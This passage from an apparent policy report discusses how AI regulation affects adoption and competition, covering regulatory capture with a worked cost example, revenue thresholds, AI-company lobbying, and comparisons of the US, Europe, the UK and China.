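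Another experiment, published in 2022, involved more than 1,000 American managers. Those who were shown proposed AI regulations attached more importance to safety and discrimination but planned to adopt less AI. The experiment measured the managers' intentions, not what their companies later did.

### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Large companies can bring it about by lobbying for rules that hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves.

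Suppose a testing rule costs every AI developer $4 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for a startup with $20 million. If the startup had been making $3 million a year in profit, it now loses $1 million a year and closes. Half of its customers, who together spend $10 million a year, move to the large company, which keeps 60% of the extra revenue as profit. The large company pays $4 million for testing and gains $6 million, so it is $2 million a year better off even if the rule doesn't improve safety.

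Overlapping rules make the problem worse. Thierer warned a House subcommittee in September 2025 that state AI laws would burden small businesses disproportionately, according to the R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*. If 20 states each required a separate annual report that cost $50,000 to prepare, even a small company would pay $1 million a year.

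A size threshold solves much of this problem. If the testing rule applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53's duties do, the startup would pay nothing and stay in business, while the large company would pay $4 million and gain no customers. Broughel also recommends thresholds for small businesses.

Thresholds can discourage growth. In France, many labour rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found in 2023 that companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%. The effect should be much smaller for frontier AI, because few developers are close to $500 million in revenue and a $4 million cost would be less than 1% of that revenue. The exemption for small developers with dangerous models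 remains the more serious problem.

The behaviour of large AI companies only partly fits the theory that they want regulation to keep out rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, although it applied mainly to very expensive models. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Companies can also influence a government by persuading it not to regulate.

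Regulatory capture is a bigger danger for licensing than for disclosure, because a licensing official can keep an established company's rivals off the market. Broughel would accept a licensing system only if it had a clear path to success, was flexible for small companies and easy to repeal, for example through an expiry date.

### Competition between countries

In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer told Congress that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". Europe does lag behind. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

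It is less clear how much of this gap regulation caused. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, so they could have affected the 2024 figures only by discouraging companies in advance. The GDPR and the EU's earlier data-protection rules may have contributed. But European startups also face 27 national systems of company and tax law and have less venture capital. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi blamed regulation, but also this fragmentation and lack of finance.

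The United Kingdom is a useful comparison because it has no general AI law, although it kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Private investment in AI there was $4.5 billion in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States. That is about a fifth as much per person, so the lack of a general AI law was not enough to close the gap.

China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023 and still became America's closest rival in AI. Its companies might have done even better without that requirement, or without American limits on chip exports. Comparing whole countries cannot separate the effects of these two policies, so it cannot show whether an early rule would make a country lose its lead.

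A country's strength also depends on how widely it uses a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread inventions through their economies, and that these differences strongly affect their growth and power. A law that made thousands of hospitals and small manufacturers afraid to use ordinary AI could therefore do more economic damage than one that required a short test of a few frontier models.

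Some rules speed up adoption. In 2000 Congress made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online contracts. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small commercial drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Hospitals might likewise adopt AI systems sooner if a law settled who is liable for the systems' mistakes.
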